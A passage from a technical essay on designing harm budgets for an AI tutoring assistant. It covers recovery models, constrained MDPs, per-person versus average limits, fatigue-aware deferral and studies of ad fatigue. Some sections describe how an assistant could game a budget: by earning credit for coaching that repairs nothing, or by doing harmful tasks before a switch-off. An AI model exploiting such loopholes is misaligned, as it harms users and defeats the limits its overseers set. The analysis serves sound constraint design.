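Here xₜ is the exposure in session t, and ρ is the share of the harm level that remains one session later.

### Why the limit should be on the rate

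With ρ at 0.9, dependence halves about every 6.6 sessions if the assistant only coaches. Under a constant exposure x, the level rises until the amount that fades each session, (1 − ρ)h, equals the amount added, so it settles at x/(1 − ρ), measured just after each exposure. An assistant that does every task pushes the level towards 10, and one that does a third of the tasks keeps it around 3.3.

A lifetime total does not reflect this recovery. Suppose the relationship lasts 300 sessions and the budget is 10 tasks. If the assistant does the first 10 tasks, dependence reaches 6.51. After 50 sessions of coaching, dependence has fallen to 0.03, but the lifetime total is still 10, so the assistant has to coach for the remaining 240 sessions. Raising the budget to 100 tasks would allow too much dependence, because the assistant could do all 100 in a row and raise dependence almost to 10.

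The natural limit is on the rate of exposure. To keep the long-run average level at 4 or below, the assistant can do up to 0.4 tasks per session for as long as the relationship lasts.

### When a constant cost is exactly right

For any ρ, as for 0.9, the final level of a learner who starts at zero is a sum of past exposures with weights that depend on time:

h_T = Σ ρᵀ⁻ᵗ xₜ

Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, use essentially the same sum for a listener's boredom with a song.

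The discounted sum of levels is simpler still. One exposure in session t adds 1 to the level at once, ρ a session later, ρ² after that, and so on. With a discount factor γ, its total contribution is γᵗ(1 + γρ + γ²ρ² + …), which equals γᵗ/(1 − γρ). Adding up all the exposures over an endless horizon gives

Σ γᵗhₜ = (1/(1 − γρ)) Σ γᵗxₜ

With γ at 0.95 and ρ at 0.9, the factor is about 6.9. If every task costs 6.9, the discounted cost equals the discounted sum of dependence, whatever order the tasks come in. The designer could also set the cost to 1 per task and divide the budget by 6.9. Either way, the assistant doesn't need to know how dependent the learner is. The same is true for undiscounted long-run averages, because average dependence equals average exposure divided by 1 − ρ.

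*DreamSmooth* (2023) proves that if a designer replaces each reward with an exponential moving average of past rewards, a policy that is optimal for the smoothed rewards is also optimal for the original ones. The harm level is the same kind of average, taken over past exposures and multiplied by 1/(1 − ρ).

The factor is sensitive to ρ. Without discounting, each task adds 10 to the lifetime sum if ρ is 0.9 and 20 if ρ is 0.95, so a designer who misjudges ρ by 0.05 can allow twice the intended harm. The constant cost is also exact only if the designer counts the harm that remains after the last session, as with the three schedules of ten tasks.

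### Where the result fails

The derivation assumes that every exposure adds the same amount of harm, which fades at the same rate, regardless of what else has happened. Even a two-state model, in which a learner is either able or dependent, can violate this assumption. Suppose any finished task makes the learner dependent, and each coaching session cures a dependent learner with probability 0.1. One task then causes 10 sessions of dependence on average. Two tasks far apart cause 20, but two in a row cause only 11 because the second just restarts the recovery, so no constant cost per task fits both cases.

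Recovery that slows with damage has the opposite effect. Suppose dependence fades by a tenth per session up to a level of 4, but only by a fiftieth above it. Doing ten tasks in a row then raises the level to 8.5 instead of 6.5, and the learner needs 38 coaching sessions instead of 5 to get back below 4. Doing every third task never takes the level past 4, so the slower recovery doesn't affect that schedule.

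Some harms recover only through good experiences. A user who abandons a system after a bad answer never sees it work well, so a month away may not restore any trust. Dependence might likewise fade only in sessions where the assistant coaches the user. If the assistant does a random share p of the tasks, average dependence settles at 10p/(1 − p) instead of 10p. The average is then 5 instead of 3.3 when p is one third, and 90 instead of 9 when p is nine tenths.

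If some of the harm is permanent, limiting the rate of exposure no longer stops the level of harm from growing. Suppose 5% of each exposure is permanent. A constant cost per exposure still gives the discounted sum exactly, with a factor of 7.6 instead of 6.9. But with exposure on one task in three, the learner has 5 units of permanent dependence after 300 sessions, which is more than the recoverable part, and the permanent part keeps growing. The designer therefore needs a limit on the lifetime total of permanent harm as well as a rate limit for the rest.

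Harm can also be non-additive even when the level is additive. In the model of Leqi and colleagues, boredom with a song reduces the reward only when that song plays, so the total loss contains a term for every pair of plays, and the term shrinks as the gap between them grows. If reminders tire a user in this way and ρ is 0.9, ten reminders at consecutive steps cause about 31 units of felt fatigue, while ten reminders spaced three steps apart cause about 17.

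Finally, losses may outweigh equal gains, as in Lee and Moray's experiment on trust. An additive budget can represent the unequal sizes, for example by assigning a cost of 2 to a bad answer and −1 to a good one, but it can't represent the fact that distrust never falls below zero. One bad answer followed by two good ones leaves no distrust, while two good answers followed by a bad one leave 2 units, even though the costs add up to zero in both cases.

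### Credit for good behaviour

A designer may still be tempted to use negative costs to model recovery. Suppose the designer assigns a cost of 1 to a task and −0.5 to a coaching session, and the total must stay at or below 4.

One argument for crediting repair against the budget is that it gives the assistant a reason to prefer coaching that repairs dependence. With a cost of zero, such coaching is treated the same as a session that repairs nothing. Chiefari, Stradi and Marchesi (2026), in *Online Resource Allocation with Replenishable Budgets*, note that when actions can restore the budget, a large Lagrange multiplier steers an algorithm towards them. If each credit matches a real repair, the net total is also the right quantity to limit.

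The case against is that the assistant can earn credit when there is nothing to repair. Coaching a learner whose dependence is already zero doesn't change the learner, but 90 sessions still earn the assistant 45 units of credit. That is enough for 49 tasks in a row, which raise dependence to 9.9. The assistant can also repeat a cycle of one task and two coaching sessions forever. Each cycle has a net cost of zero, but dependence ends up moving between 3.0 and 3.7.

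The refunds in the earlier telescoping sum don't have this flaw. They equal the actual fall in the harm level, so a learner gets none when the harm level is already zero. But the designer has to know the harm level to calculate them.

Credit can also distort training. Negative costs push the multiplier down, and Chiefari and colleagues warn that this can make an algorithm exceed its budget. With several budgets, an action that badly depletes one may still look best because it restores another. For example, an assistant might win back a learner's trust by doing more tasks well, and the gain in trust would hide the learner's growing dependence.

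The same issue arises between training episodes. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) distinguishes a measure that adds up only the violations from a weaker one that lets underspending cancel them. Under the weaker measure, the earlier three-learner training cycle has a net violation of zero, although one learner in three is 20 units over budget. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Müller, Ramponi and colleagues say they don't consider such compensation safe in practice. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), Müller, Alatur and colleagues add that guarantees that allow cancellation cover only the final mixture of policies, not the learning process.

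So credit is easier to defend as repayment after harm than as savings before it.

### Floors, windows and refilling budgets

A floor at zero allows repayment but not savings. The account after each session is

Aₜ = max(0, Aₜ₋₁ + cₜ)

and the assistant must keep it at or below 4. This is the same as a budget of 4 units that refills by half a unit per coaching session and never holds more than 4. Without that cap, a refilling budget is just a negative cost under another name.

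A rolling-window rule limits recent exposures, for example to four tasks in any 12 consecutive sessions. Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili (2026) study such rules in *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints*, where every block of w consecutive actions must satisfy the limit. The rule becomes a per-step limit when w is 1 and an ordinary cumulative budget when w equals the horizon.

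All the rules in this table allow one task in three over the long run. The last column gives the highest level of dependence that each rule could allow in 300 sessions, if dependence fades by a tenth per session.

| Rule | Tasks in a row after 90 coaching sessions | Highest possible dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks in 300 sessions | 100 | 10.0 |
| Credit of 0.5 per coaching session, limit of 4 | 49 | 10.0 |
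| The same with a floor at zero | 4 | 5.4 |
| At most four tasks in any 12 sessions | 4 | 4.8 |

The window is slightly stricter than the floor because it blocks a burst that follows a period of steady use. But it counts a task in full for 12 sessions and then not at all, although 28% of the task's effect remains at that point. The state also has to record the last 11 actions, which gives 2,048 possible histories, while the floor needs only one number.

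Hosseini and colleagues prove that a steady action is optimal when the reward is concave, the set of allowed blocks is convex and unchanged by rotating the order of actions within a block, and the window divides the horizon evenly. Convexity rules out all-or-nothing tasks, but if the assistant could do part of a task, it would lose nothing by doing a third of each one. They also show that an agent that has to learn the rewards may fail badly if it can't move from one steady action to another without breaking the limit.

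*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) adds the remaining budget to the CMDP's state and gives it its own update rule. The paper uses this to enforce an ordinary cost limit, but a designer could change the rule so that it also refills the budget.

The linear model implies how large the refill should be. If dependence h must stay below 4, the room left is 4 − h, and each session restores a tenth of h, which is 0.4 units for a learner at the limit and 0.1 for a learner at 1. A fixed refill is therefore too large for a learner with low dependence and may be too small for one near the limit.

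### What research on bandits assumes about recovery

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options while learning how rewarding each one is. Researchers measure its success by regret, the reward it loses compared with a benchmark. Several papers add recovery to this problem, and their assumptions differ in ways that matter for harm.

*Recovering Bandits* (Pike-Burke and Grünewälder, 2019) models each option's reward as an unknown function of the time since the agent last chose it. A shopper who has just bought a television has no use for another, but may want one years later. Each choice resets this time to zero, so ten reminders yesterday have the same effect today as one. The model therefore suits the two-state learner better than it suits accumulating harm. Its recovery curve can rise and then fall, whereas *Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards*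 (2021) assumes that a longer rest never lowers the reward. Because finding the best plan for the whole horizon is intractable in all but the easiest cases, Pike-Burke and Grünewälder compare their algorithms with the best plan a few steps ahead. For some standard families of recovery curves, regret relative to that plan grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

In Leqi and colleagues' model, the effects of exposure accumulate and fade linearly, with some random noise. If the options are identical and there is no noise, they prove that always choosing the currently best option is optimal, which means rotating through all of them. If the options differ, it can be better to let a favourite recover for longer. When the fading rates are unknown, their algorithm first plays each option many times in a row to estimate them, and its regret grows roughly as T^(2/3) over T rounds.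 The estimation takes about 100 of the first 1,000 rounds. That much repetition is tolerable when the harm is boredom with a song, but a designer who measured dependence this way would be deliberately causing it.

By contrast, *Fatigue-Aware Bandits for Dependent Click Models* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) includes no recovery. An item becomes less attractive with each similar item already shown in the sequence. In all these models, fatigue matters only because it lowers the reward, so a platform that could keep exhausted users clicking would lose no reward.

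Knapsack problems are closer to a harm budget because their limit is a constraint. In the standard version, actions use up resources until they run out. *Non-monotonic Resource Utilization in the Bandits with Knapsacks Problem* (Kumar and Kleinberg, 2022) lets actions restore resources too, and assumes a fallback action that earns no reward but adds to every budget on average. Regret stays below a constant, however long the problem lasts, if the agent knows the outcome probabilities, and grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds if it has to learn them.

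*Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) also covers rewards and costs that change arbitrarily. Let b be the initial budget per round and β the least that the fallback restores. The paper's algorithm earns at least a fraction (b + β)/(1 + β) of what the best fixed action would earn without any budget, minus a term that grows more slowly than the horizon under suitable conditions. To derive the fraction, suppose the agent takes an action of cost 1 with probability p and the fallback otherwise. Its average spending is p − (1 − p)β, and setting this equal to b gives p = (b + β)/(1 + β). With b at one third, a refill of 0.5 raises the guarantee from 33% to 56%. Chiefari and colleagues prove a guarantee with the same fraction against a benchmark that can change its action every round, for an agent that sees all rewards and costs before choosing.

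In all three knapsack models, the refill doesn't depend on how much budget is left, and the agent can store any amount. Those assumptions fit a warehouse, where unsold stock stays on the shelf, but they would let an assistant save unused budget and do more harm later. Kumar and Kleinberg's algorithm also keeps a reserve that shrinks towards the end, so that little budget goes unused. That is sensible for stock that will be worthless afterwards, but it would leave a learner with an exam after the last session most exposed to harm just before the exam.

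## Budgets that hold on average and budgets that hold for each person

The standard constraint limits the average cost over everyone who uses the system. Suppose the assistant does all 30 tasks for a random third of its learners and only coaches the rest, as in the earlier mixture of training policies. The average cost of 10 and average reward of 22 are the same as if it did 10 tasks for every learner, so the two policies are equally good in a CMDP, although a school would probably not consider them equally good.

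### What the average guarantees

If costs are never negative, a limit of d on the average also limits how many people can have high costs. By Markov's inequality, the share of people whose total cost is k or more is at most d/k, because a larger share would by itself push the average above d. With a budget of 10, at most half of the learners can have a cost of 20 or more, and at most a third can have a cost of 30 or more. The policy above reaches the second bound exactly, so the limit on the average can't guarantee a smaller share. When k is 10 or less, the inequality rules nothing out.

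If recovery subtracts from the cumulative cost, even this guarantee no longer holds, because negative totals for some learners can offset very large totals for others in the average.

### Stricter limits

Let C be one learner's total cost. A designer can replace the limit on the average of C with one of four others:

- A limit on the probability of overspending, such as P(C > 10) ≤ 0.1.
- A limit on the worst tail. The average of C among the worst-off tenth of learners, for example, must be at most 10. The usual name for this average is conditional value at risk.
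- A limit that is never exceeded. The running total must stay at or below 10 after every session, for every learner, with probability 1.
- A limit that holds afresh from every reachable history. Whatever has happened so far, the expected cost of the remaining sessions must be at most some threshold, here also 10.

The table applies each limit to the original example, without discounting.

| Limit | Largest share of learners who could get all 30 tasks | Best average reward |
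|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 in 3 | 22 |
| Probability of overspending | 1 in 10 | 22.8 |
| Worst tail | 1 in 30 | 22 |
| Never exceeded | None | 22 |
| Afresh from every history | About 15% | 22 |

The limit on probability is stricter in some respects, but it can allow a higher average cost. Like the earlier limit on crossing a threshold, it lets the assistant do all 30 tasks for a tenth of learners. If the assistant does 10 for everyone else, the average cost rises to 12. A designer who also cares how far people go over budget therefore needs to constrain the average as well.

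The tail limit does account for the size of the excess. If the assistant does all 30 tasks for one learner in 30, the worst-off tenth already averages 10, so the assistant can only coach the others. The reward is then 18.4, so an assistant that maximises reward would instead do 10 tasks for each learner.

McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes limits on the final total from "anytime" limits on the running total. For a limit that must hold in every run, the two are equivalent when costs can't be negative. They differ when the cost is the change in dependence, because coaching then has a negative cost. A limit of 1 on the final total allows the assistant to do ten tasks in a row at the start of the course if later coaching brings the total back down to 1, while an anytime limit of 1 forbids it.

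### Why the state has to include the spent cost

In the original example, every task has a cost of exactly 1, so the assistant can obey a limit that must never be exceeded by following a timetable. Suppose instead that a task costs 0 or 2 with equal probability, depending on whether the learner studies the finished work. The average cost is still 1. An assistant that doesn't record the costs can safely do only five tasks, since all five might cost 2, and it earns 20. An assistant that records them can continue until the total reaches the limit of 10. It does about ten tasks on average and earns about 22, as much as the average budget allows.

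Reducing the average budget cannot replace the record. With an average budget of 5, the assistant could still do all 30 tasks for one learner in six. McMahan and Zhu prove in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that policies optimal under an average or probability constraint can exceed a strict limit by an arbitrarily large amount, and that shrinking the budget until they comply can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward.

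Milosevic and colleagues give a small counterexample to any rule based only on the current state and action. An agent with a budget of 1 first chooses between an action that costs 0 and one that costs 1. Both lead to the same state, where a risky action costs 1. The agent may take the risky action if it has spent nothing but must avoid it if it has already spent 1. A rule that assigns one value to the risky action in that state can't be right for both histories. Two learners in session 11 can differ in the same way if one has had ten tasks done for them and the other none.

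Once the state includes the spent cost, the constraint can be built into the list of available actions. McMahan and Zhu construct the larger problem as follows:

1. Start with the initial state and a spent cost of zero.
2. For each pair of state and spent cost reached so far, keep only the actions whose highest possible cost still fits in the budget.
3. Add every pair that those actions could lead to, and repeat until the last step.

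The result is an ordinary Markov decision process with no constraint, which any standard algorithm can solve. There may be pairs from which every action could exceed the budget, and the optimal policy avoids them. No such pairs exist if a zero-cost action such as coaching is always available. McMahan and Zhu also show that an optimal policy never needs to randomise, so a school can avoid random decisions, to which it might object.

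Sauté RL (2022), which tracks the remaining budget, used the same idea in deep reinforcement learning before this analysis. According to *Beyond Hard Constraints*, it enforces limits at each step but needs fresh interaction with the environment to track the budget. The assistant would therefore have to train on real or simulated learners instead of past records.

The remaining budget is less useful for enforcing the average limit. *Beyond Hard Constraints* warns that tracking it exactly works in a deterministic environment but not in a random one. An action may fit the budget on average, but an unlucky outcome can leave less budget than the expected cost of even the safest continuation. The agent then has no permitted action, even though the average over all learners may be well within the limit.

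Ending the interaction when someone goes over budget also doesn't prevent them from going over. McMahan and Zhu point out that, in models that stop the episode at the first violation, the agent keeps the reward it has already earned, so it has an incentive to take unsafe actions. An assistant that the school switches off for overdependent learners might still do the tasks that make them overdependent, if those tasks earn enough reward before it is switched off.

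### What a never-exceeded limit costs

In the examples so far, a never-exceeded limit barely reduces the reward when the assistant keeps a record, but it can reduce the reward a lot when large harms are rare. Suppose one finished task in a hundred makes a learner give up on working alone, at a cost of 11, and the other tasks cost nothing. Thirty tasks cost 3.3 on average, so the average budget of 10 allows them all, for a reward of 30, but about 26% of learners go over 10. The never-exceeded limit forbids every task, because any one of them might cost 11, and the reward falls to 18.

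The result is also very sensitive to the budget. With a budget of 10.9, the assistant can still only coach. At 11, it can do every task until the first costly one, and the reward jumps to about 28.4. McMahan and Zhu prove that a slight change in either the budget or the costs can cause such jumps. This is a problem for harms that designers infer from surveys, because no survey measures dependence to within 1%. The average limit doesn't have this problem here, since the assistant can do all 30 tasks under a budget of 10, 10.9 or 11.

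The best policy is also harder to compute when the limit must never be exceeded. For an average limit, a computer can find the best policy by solving a linear programme in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy under a never-exceeded limit is NP-complete, even with one state, two actions and no randomness. No known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

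The proof uses the knapsack problem, in which a packer chooses the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. For example, suppose the assistant has a budget of 10 and three possible tasks. An essay adds 5 to the reward and costs 6, while two problem sets each add 4 and cost 5. If the total cost can never exceed 10, the best choice is both problem sets, which add 8. The essay has a better ratio of reward to cost, but doing it leaves too little budget for a problem set. If the cost only has to average at most 10, the assistant can do the essay and then one problem set with probability 4/5, which adds 8.2 on average. Randomising lets it use the leftover budget, so it can choose tasks in order of their ratios. Without randomising, it may have to compare combinations of tasks, and each extra task doubles the number of combinations.

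This result is less of an obstacle when a harm budget is counted in whole units, because the difficulty depends on how many different totals are possible. A budget of 10 with whole-unit costs allows only 11. With finely graded costs, the number of possible totals can double at every step. In McMahan and Zhu's test with random costs between 0 and 1, the exact method took about a minute for only 15 steps.

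Rounding the costs down makes the problem manageable, and the method then handled 100 steps in about two seconds. It guaranteed at least the optimal reward, but it could exceed the budget by up to 10%. To stay within the budget, the designer can run the same method with a budget about 9% smaller. The method then guarantees only the optimal reward for the smaller budget, which may be much lower, as the jump at 11 shows.

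The problem is harder still when several harms each have a budget that must never be exceeded. With two or more such limits, even finding a policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard, so no efficient method can guarantee a compliant policy with nearly the best reward. McMahan shows that relaxing the limits slightly avoids this difficulty. His algorithm runs in polynomial time for a fixed number of limits, earns at least as much reward as the best policy that obeys them exactly, and exceeds each limit by at most a small chosen amount. It handles limits on averages, probabilities and worst cases, including combinations of these types. He says it is the first polynomial-time approximation for limits on probability, which researchers introduced more than a decade earlier.

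### A limit that restarts after every history

An average taken at the start of a course can hide what happens to a learner later. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, therefore require the expected discounted cost from every reachable history onwards to stay within a threshold θ(s) that depends on the current state. The policy that picks a third of learners for full help breaks this rule once it has done one task for a learner, because it can then be expected to do 29 more for them.

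In their main example, a process starts in one of two states with equal probability and then moves to a shared third state, where one action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The threshold is 0 for the first starting state and 1 elsewhere. In the learner's case, the starting states might be a beginner, who should never become dependent, and an advanced student, who can tolerate a little dependence, and both reach the same exercise. A policy based only on the exercise can't do it for either student, so it earns no reward, but a policy that also takes the starting state into account can do it for the advanced student.

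Gan and Mandal prove that finding the best policy without such memory is NP-hard, even when approximate solutions and small violations are allowed. Allowing memory makes the problem tractable. For each state, their algorithm calculates which pairs of future reward and future cost a compliant policy can achieve. It starts with a set large enough to include every achievable pair and repeatedly removes those that no permitted continuation can produce. When the policy runs, it stores one target pair instead of the whole history and updates that pair after each step.

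For a fixed discount factor, the algorithm runs in polynomial time, comes within a chosen ε of the best reward, and exceeds each limit by at most a chosen δ. However, its computation grows exponentially with the number of separate harms. The only run that Gan and Mandal illustrate has four states and five actions.

This rule limits expected future cost and ignores what a person has already suffered. Suppose the assistant does a learner's task with probability 10/11 in each of the first 20 sessions, but switches permanently to coaching the first time it doesn't do the task. If it never switches, it also does all of the last ten tasks. Until those last ten sessions begin, a learner who has not been switched to coaching can expect the assistant to do exactly ten more tasks. Expected future cost therefore never exceeds the threshold of 10, yet the assistant does all 30 tasks for about 15% of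 learners.

A fresh allowance makes sense only for a harm that has faded. For a harm that remains, the designer can include the accumulated cost in the state and set the threshold to 10 minus that cost. Without discounting, this becomes the limit that is never exceeded, because a learner who finished the course with more than 10 units would have a negative threshold and no sessions left.

### Users who differ in vulnerability

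The choice between these limits matters most when some people are easier to harm. Suppose one learner in ten finds coaching so hard that a coached session earns only 0.2. Doing a task for such a learner adds 0.8 to the reward, compared with 0.4 for anyone else. Under the average budget, the assistant does all 30 tasks for each of these learners and about eight for each of the others. The learners who most need practice get none, because skipping it adds the most reward for them. If the limit of 10 applies to each learner instead, the assistant does ten tasks for everyone, and the average reward falls from 22 to 21.2.

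An equal limit on recorded cost still doesn't mean equal harm. If each task creates 3 units of dependence in these learners but the cost signal charges 1, ten tasks leave them with 30 units. Charging the correct 3 units cuts their allowance to three tasks. That protects them as well as other learners, but it gives the least help to the people who find coaching hardest, and an adult learner might reasonably call it paternalistic. Under the average budget, the correct charge leaves them with no finished tasks, because a unit of budget spent on them now adds only 0.27.

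The average and the probability limit also don't depend on whether the learners who go over budget are chosen by chance or predictable. If chance decides which tenth goes over, everyone faces the same risk at the start, and some people would consider that fair. If the designer could have identified that tenth in advance, the other learners benefit at their expense. The tail limit gives more weight to the worst-off, but it averages over the worst tenth, so it can still be met when a very vulnerable 1% goes far over budget. Separate limits for each group would prevent this, if the designer knows who belongs to which group.

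A limit that must never be exceeded works like a right, since no gain to other learners can justify taking someone over 10. This is its main moral attraction, but it can also reduce the reward of the people it protects. In the example with the rare cost of 11, about 74% of learners would have completed all 30 tasks unharmed without the limit, and each of them loses 12 units of reward because of it. A learner who understood the odds might prefer to take the risk.

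### A limit on the record

Even the strictest limit applies only to the costs in the record. Tomashevskiy notes that the guarantee of his per-step filter depends on an accurate cost estimate. Suppose every task creates 1 unit of dependence, but a noisy survey records 0 or 2 with equal probability. The assistant stops when the record reaches the budget of 10, so no learner's record exceeds it. But about 38% of learners get more than ten tasks, and about 6% get more than 15. The average is still about ten, because the survey's random errors cancel out across learners, though not for each learner.

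## User fatigue and lost trust as cost signals

Designers usually budget what they can count, such as finished tasks in the learner's example. For a tired or distrustful user, they might count reminders sent, cases reviewed or wrong answers given. Such a count is a good cost signal only if the harm passes the reordering and doubling tests.

Researchers measure fatigue as a fall in a person's performance or attention under load. Trust is willingness to rely on a system, whether or not the system deserves it, so some losses of trust are correct responses to mistakes and shouldn't count as harm.

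### An expert who tires during a session

A radiologist made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when a typical day has about 50. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* cites this case as a reason to account for fatigue when an AI system shares work with a person. The paper's system, FALCON, goes through a series of images and either classifies each one or sends it to a human expert. Earlier systems of this type modeled the expert as equally accurate all day.

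FALCON's state contains the current image and n, the number of cases the expert has already had in the session. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer, whoever gives it. The cost is 1 for each case that goes to the expert. The expert's accuracy A(n) improves during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

A(n) = A₀ + (A_peak − A₀)(n/n_peak)²  up to n_peak cases

A(n) = A_base + (A_peak − A_base) / (1 + exp(k(n − n_mid)))  after that

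In the first of the paper's three example curves, accuracy starts at 0.9, peaks at 1 and declines towards 0.7, with k = 0.1. For a session of 100 images, the peak comes at 5 cases and the midpoint of the decline at 37.5.

| Cases done | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 |
| 5 | 1.000 |
| 30 | 0.904 |
| 45 | 0.796 |
| 80 | 0.704 |
| 95 | 0.701 |

Going from 30 cases to 45 lowers accuracy by about 0.11, while going from 80 to 95 lowers it by about 0.003. Both runs of 15 cases have a cost of 15, but the first does about 33 times as much damage. The first five cases also have a cost, even though they make the expert better.

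The order of the cases makes no difference in this simulation, because the expert doesn't recover within a session and the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on the image. After N cases, the expert's expected number of correct answers is A(1) + A(2) + … + A(N). So fatigue in FALCON passes the reordering test and fails the doubling test, like the other harms that are a nonlinear function of a count.

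For a fixed number of referrals, the best policy is therefore to send the images the AI is most likely to get wrong, however tired the expert is. Knowing the workload helps the system decide how many cases to send, but not when to send them. This would change if tired experts lost more accuracy on hard images than on easy ones, which seems likely for real radiologists.

### What FALCON's budget limits

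FALCON sets both a lower and an upper limit on the expert's share of the work. In the paper's example, the share must stay between 55% and 65%, which leaves the AI about 40% of the images. PPO-Lagrangian training adjusts one multiplier for each limit, and the lower limit's multiplier makes referrals to the expert more attractive when the expert gets less than 55% of the images. The cost is undiscounted, so the constraint applies to the expert's actual share.

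A floor is odd in a harm budget. On the first example curve, an expert's accuracy after 55 cases is 0.74, about 85% of the way down from the peak to the bottom, so the constraint requires most of the fatigue that the curve allows. It is better understood as a staffing rule that fixes how much work the person does.

Fatigue enters the model only through the reward, because a tired expert gets fewer answers right. If exhausted experts stayed accurate by trying harder, FALCON's reward would not favor sending them fewer cases. To protect the expert, a designer could remove the floor and cap the number of cases instead. After the fifth case, accuracy only falls, so on this curve keeping it at 0.85 or above means sending at most 37 cases.

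That limit would have to hold in every session, but PPO-Lagrangian enforces only an average. Alternating between sessions of 10 and 64 cases also averages 37, and the long sessions end with an accuracy of 0.72. A limit of 37 wouldn't suit everybody either, because for the paper's set of colon-tissue images, the middle of the decline can fall anywhere from a quarter of the way to halfway through a session's cases.

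A limit on fatigue can also conflict with a budget for another harm. Coaching takes more effort from the learner than receiving finished work does. Suppose the learner can manage 15 coaching sessions before tiring of the course, and the dependence budget allows ten finished tasks. The assistant can then fill only 25 of the 30 sessions, so the designer has to relax one of the limits or leave five sessions empty.

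### How well FALCON did

The paper compares FALCON with four other systems on four sets of images. Each system's score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the AI's share of the cases, which is roughly the average accuracy, in percent, over all the ways to divide the work. FALCON scored highest on all four sets, beating the next-best system by 3.0 points on a standard set of photographs with 100 classes and by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the others.

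A second test on the photographs varied how quickly the expert tired. Some systems had trained on the fatigue pattern used in the test, and others had not.

| Fatigue | FALCON, familiar pattern | Best rival, familiar pattern | FALCON, new pattern | Best rival, new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 79.6 | 78.8 | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| Normal | 76.9 | 73.1 | 76.2 | 71.6 |
| Rapid | 72.4 | 67.4 | 71.7 | 67.5 |

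Dividing the work did better than leaving it all to one side when fatigue was more than slight, but it brought no improvement when fatigue was slight.

It's less clear why FALCON performs better. Since the timing of referrals doesn't matter in the simulation, an advantage at the same average workload has to come from choosing better images to refer or from dividing the cases more evenly between sessions. The paper also tested a competing method with FALCON's memory component but without the constrained training. Adding the memory improved that method when the AI handled most of the images and made it worse when the expert did. This suggests that memory alone doesn't explain FALCON's advantage, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from modelling fatigue.

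All the experts in these tests are simulated. The closest the paper comes to real people is a curve from a study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' rate of correct recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, with no warm-up. FALCON still outperformed the other methods when a simulated expert on the colon images followed this curve. I count this as support for the curve's general shape rather than a test of the system with tired people. The paper lists the lack of real human studies among its limitations.

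Two other simplifications matter for accumulated harm. Every case counts as equally tiring, regardless of difficulty, and the workload returns to zero before each session to approximate a night's rest, so fatigue can't build up over a week of long shifts. According to the paper, the shape of the curve also varies with the work. Performance on simple, repetitive tasks often declines exponentially, so the first cases reduce it the most, while performance on complex tasks tends to follow the S-shape. A designer therefore can't assume that a cost curve from one job fits another.

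Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, note that an AI system that asks a person for advice too often can burden them and make their later advice worse. They suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward for each request, or counting requests in the state and stopping the agent from asking once it reaches a limit. This limit holds in every run, unlike FALCON's limit on the average. But in their model the adviser's reliability can change only at random, so asking too often never lowers it.

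### Measuring the delayed effects of advertising

Advertising provides much better evidence about real people, because companies can vary the number of ads shown to millions of users and wait to see the effects. Google calls a decline in users' tendency to click on ads "ads blindness" and an increase "ads sightedness."

Blindness to ads is hard to measure. Suppose one group of users sees more ads than another for three months. The two groups' clicks differ partly because they see different ads today, and partly because three months of ads have changed how they respond. Only the second effect has accumulated, and it is often much smaller than the first. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that a change of season or a software update can shift the first effect by more than the size of the second. They found it basically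 impossible to correct for this with statistical models, so they changed the experiment.

Their solution was a "post-period", in which both groups see the same ads after the three months end. Any difference that remains must come from what the users saw before. This method gives no result until the treatment has ended, so they added a second comparison. Every day, they pick a fresh random sample of ordinary users and show them the heavier ads for that day only. These users and the long-term group see the same ads that day but have different histories, so the researchers can follow the change while it is happening.

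A company could use the same design to study reminders from an assistant. It would send frequent reminders to one group and few to another for three months, then give both groups the same schedule and compare how often they respond.

Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' tendency to click moved gradually towards a new level, and exponential curves with one common speed fitted all ten changes reasonably well. The linear recovery model also produces curves with a common speed. Under a constant exposure x, its harm level after t steps is x(1 − ρᵗ)/(1 − ρ), so x scales the effect and the fading rate ρ sets how quickly it develops. In that model a constant cost per exposure gives the right long-run total, so the Google result mildly supports additive budgets. The support is only mild because the measurements are averages over many users, and a population in which each person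 suddenly stops looking at ads, at different times, could produce an equally smooth curve.

Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that blindness and sightedness depended on the quality of the ads that users had previously seen or clicked, judged by the ad's relevance and the page it led to. A good ad makes users more willing to click on the next one, so a cost of 1 per ad would have the wrong sign for good ads. A cost based on quality might work better. Google halved the number of ads in mobile search over two years in response to this work, and Hohnhold and colleagues say that both users and the business benefited, though they were describing their own employer's decision.

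### Twenty-one months of radio ads

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer experiment by the internet radio company Pandora on listeners who hear ads between songs. The experiment assigned listeners to three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads in each break. Each of the nine resulting groups kept its schedule from June 2014 to April 2016. Almost 35 million people took part.

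Quartz reported that one extra ad per hour led to about 2% less listening in the final month, and that the drop from three ads to four was about the same as the drop from seven to eight. So each extra ad did about the same harm to listening within the range Pandora tried. For the same number of ads per hour, Goli and colleagues found a slight preference for shorter and more frequent breaks.

These results come close to supporting an additive cost, but they cover only part of the reordering test. Nobody's schedule changed during the experiment, so it doesn't show whether a heavy year followed by a light one does the same harm as the reverse order.

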